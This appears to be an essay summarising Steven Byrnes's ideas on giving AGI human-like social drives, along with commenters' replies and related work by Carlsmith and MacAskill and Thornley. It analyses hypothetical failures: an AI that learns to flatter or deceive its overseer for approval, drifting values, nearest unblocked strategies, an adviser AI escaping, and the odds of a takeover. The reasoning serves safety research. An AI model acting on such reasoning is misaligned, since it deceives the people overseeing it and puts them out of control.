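Finally, Byrnes's optimist suggests that programmers might adjust the AI's need for real-world feedback. If human decency fades without occasional contact with people who can catch us out, some mechanism must cause this, and perhaps programmers could weaken it in the AI. The pessimist suspects that the need has deeper causes.

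### Two routes to pride

An AI that nobody could catch would need a motive that works without an audience, and Byrnes's main candidate is pride. In his example, Bob could become a proud wine connoisseur by two routes. On the *person-first* route, he takes up wine because people he admires love it. On the *desire-first* route, he loves wine from the start. When he hears a stranger praise it, some of his excitement attaches to her, so he comes to admire her and takes pride in being someone she would respect.

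Byrnes thinks a second mechanism may contribute, in which people find a subject rewarding to share because they enjoy it themselves. He used to think this happened because people mistakenly assume that others have the same tastes. If that were right, a very intelligent AI would soon correct the mistake and might lose the pride that depended on it. He now leans towards explaining it by some kind of cross-talk between thoughts, which better knowledge wouldn't necessarily remove. He is still unsure and considers the question important.

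Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for AI. Suppose programmers make an AI want the approval of Hugh, an honest man, and Hugh approves of 1,000 of its answers. Perhaps 900 were honest and correct, 60 flattered him, and 40 contained errors he didn't notice. Because Hugh approved of all these answers but only most were honest, the AI is likely to learn to come across well to him rather than to be honest. The difference may hardly show while Hugh can check the AI's work, but once he can't, Byrnes expects an AI of this kind to be "happy to lie, cheat, and steal" for approval.

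Byrnes doubts that the AI would learn honest ways of pleasing Hugh first and then stop its values from changing before it discovered dishonest ones, though programmers might hope for this. An AI learning to predict a conversation needs to know how it comes across, because that determines what the other person does next, while whether it is really honest often makes no immediate difference.

Byrnes prefers the desire-first route, and would start with an AI that hates confusion and loves understanding things. This drive alone offers no protection, since a swindler also benefits from seeing his situation clearly. But Byrnes hopes the drive would grow into pride in telling people the truth, as he thinks it did in him. He admits that he may be drawn to an AI with his own temperament because it is familiar. Still, if designers copy a human pattern, they can use experience of humans to anticipate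 what might go wrong.

Even if this worked, an honest agent would not necessarily be kind. A conqueror could truthfully announce the date of his invasion. Honesty would protect people from an agent with overwhelming power only if something also made the agent care about them.

### The updating dilemma

Whichever route they chose, the programmers would have to decide how long to let the AI's feelings keep changing. During training, some system labels the AI's actions as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. These labels shape the AI's gut reactions, which influence what it wants. Continuing this process and stopping it both cause serious problems, as in the example of the official and the bribes.

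If training continues, the AI will be subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. Suppose the programmers use people's pleased expressions as a sign that the AI has behaved well. This may work tolerably while the AI can only answer questions. Once it can design drugs or rewrite memories, it can produce the same expressions without behaving well, and training will shape its values toward producing them.

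If the updates stop, nobody can corrupt the AI's values in this way, but its understanding of the world keeps changing and the old reactions may no longer fit. Suppose the AI has learned to be horrified by killing, and later finds out how to copy human minds and run them as software. If there are two identical copies of a woman, does deleting one kill her? What about pausing her for a thousand years? The AI's training didn't settle whether its horror applies to these acts. Byrnes thinks that philosophical reflection could cause severe shifts of this kind even if the AI never used any new technology.

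Overwhelming power makes the first problem much worse, because the AI can control the people whose reactions are supposed to correct it. Stopping the updates avoids this, and an AI with fixed values might keep behaving well even if nobody could catch or punish it. But if those values were slightly wrong, or became wrong as the world changed, people could not correct them.

Byrnes describes a related dilemma about whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. Locking them in rules out moral progress and may produce something brittle, but without it designers can't predict what the AI will want after radical changes. He found both options in each dilemma so unacceptable that he kept switching between them.

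He now leans mostly towards letting the AI's feelings and values keep changing, as human ones do, and trusting it to use foresight to preserve what it considers important. A commenter suggests that the AI could predict where a change in its values would eventually lead, and refuse the change if it would lead to torture, for example. But the AI would have to do this without also protecting every accidental quirk of its early training.

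An AI that looks ahead can only protect the values it has at that point, so foresight won't help if those values have already drifted, as a ruler's may have under the influence of flattery.

### Status behind the search for truth

Byrnes bases his honest AI partly on people who love working things out, so it matters what motivates them. One commenter suspected it was status. People may choose among countless subjects to investigate and people to disagree with by subconsciously calculating the effect on their status. An AI with no interest in status would need another way to choose.

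Byrnes answers that the AI should also have some long-term goals, such as a good future, and that these would help it choose. He also rejects the idea that evolution made people seek status while hiding the motive from them. He argues that nobody could edit the code of an untrained image classifier so that, after training on ordinary photographs, it is confused only about the tyres of the Toyota Camry, and that genes have no better way to confuse people about one particular motive. In his account, status-seeking, the wish for credit and obedience to norms all come from the approval drive, so none of them is a secret means to another. He adds that people sometimes stand by a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

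But status could still influence people's curiosity even if it is neither an innate nor a hidden goal. Another commenter suggests that the pleasure of being right may include some expectation that one's peers will eventually agree. This is hard to rule out, since people who defend an unpopular view often hope that later generations will recognize they were right. If the love of truth depends on that hope, it may weaken in an agent so much stronger than people that it has no peers to convince.

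### Slow drift and intricate machinery

A second objection is that the AI's goals might gradually override its scruples. One version is the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem, in which programmers block one way of reaching a goal and the AI takes the most similar way still open. Suppose an AI wants universal bliss but is too proud to violate society's norms. It could push those norms a little further each decade until most people regarded the heroin drip as ordinary medicine. Byrnes's pessimist thinks this could happen without any conscious plan, just as human culture has drifted with hardly anybody intending it.

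The optimist replies that pride need not be short-sighted. An AI that was proud of respecting people would notice if it was steering their culture, and would object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single dominant superintelligence could look ahead. The pessimist complains that the optimist treats the AI's virtues as indifferent to consequences when that makes the AI safe, and as far-sighted when that is more convenient. The optimist sees no contradiction, because a person can care about both being decent today and the future she is helping to create, as parts of one life story.

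Byrnes concludes that the problem could well arise in practice, though it isn't unsolvable in principle. The optimist's point about foresight also has a drawback. One agent in charge of everything is better placed to notice a slow drift, but if that agent welcomed the drift, nobody else could stop it.

The design may also be too intricate. It needs labels for human feelings, a habit of imagining approval, a love of understanding and a poorly understood kind of cross-talk between thoughts. Byrnes's pessimist calls it a "convoluted Rube Goldberg plan" and doubts that it could survive extreme power imbalances or an AI's ability to modify itself. The optimist is encouraged that studying humans has revealed a possibility nobody would have invented from scratch, and suggests that it looks convoluted only because we lack the right concepts. That gives us good reason to research the design further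 but little reason to trust it. Even the optimist says it would be surprising if the best plan were the one that imitates biology. Byrnes thinks an AI with these drives would choose to keep them, but says he hasn't considered this very carefully.

### Limiting the power as well

Byrnes's favourite plan, which doesn't rely on social drives alone, is to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that could read every book and website but not change them. It would think about how to protect the world from ruthless superintelligence and explain the options to people, who would decide what to do. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse.

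An adviser has much less power than a ruler because people can ignore it, but an AI adviser might be persuasive enough to convince them of almost anything. If it cared too much about the future, it might also escape and act on its own. Byrnes also considers an AI meant to act alone from the start. He expects that it would become a global dictator, with luck a benevolent one that eventually gave up power. He doesn't know how to determine in detail what kind of future it would want.

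Some people would rather scan human brains and run them as software. An emulated brain would already have human social drives, so nobody would have to design them. But even a perfect copy of a kind person would be in a situation no kind person has faced, and Byrnes thinks extreme power imbalances and new technology would still be a problem.

Another alternative is to make AIs very averse to risk, as William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose in *Risk-Averse AIs*. A commenter on Byrnes's paper argued that such an AI would accept a small, reliable payment rather than gamble on taking over. As a rough formula, it cooperates if

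*q* × *u* > *p*

where *q* is the chance that people pay, *u* is how much it values the payment as a share of how much it would value ruling the universe, and *p* is the chance that a takeover would succeed. If *u* is 0.99 for a payment of $500 and people almost always pay, the AI will cooperate even when a rebellion has a 90 percent chance of success. But for an agent with overwhelming power, *p* is practically 1. Byrnes objects that nobody's offers are worth much to an AI that can take what it wants without risk. The commenter suggested letting the AI control its own payments, so that cooperating was never the riskier choice. Byrnes would count an AI beyond human control as a failure, even if it protected people from other AIs.

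Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, questions whether a safe AI needs human-like drives. Writing mainly about AI built with current methods, he argues that an AI need only follow instructions and reliably reject any chance to seize power. Its reasons for doing so could be unlike human virtue, much as an image classifier can reliably recognise cats without processing images as people do. He accepts that strange motives would make an AI's behaviour harder to predict in new situations, and that an AI barred from one harmful action might still choose a similar one that isn't ruled out (the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem). He also thinks that relying on such motives in an AI smarter than humans would be extremely dangerous, and that people should stop doing so as quickly as possible.

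In Carlsmith's framework, an AI's decision to go rogue depends on how satisfied it is without doing so, how averse it is to the actions required, how much it fears failure, and how much it wants the power at stake. Overwhelming power removes the fear of failure. Social drives could still make the AI content with an ordinary role and unwilling to hurt or deceive anyone. But they could also make it want power more, since an agent that wants to make everyone happy, or to have everyone admire it, would be far more able to do so if it ruled the world.
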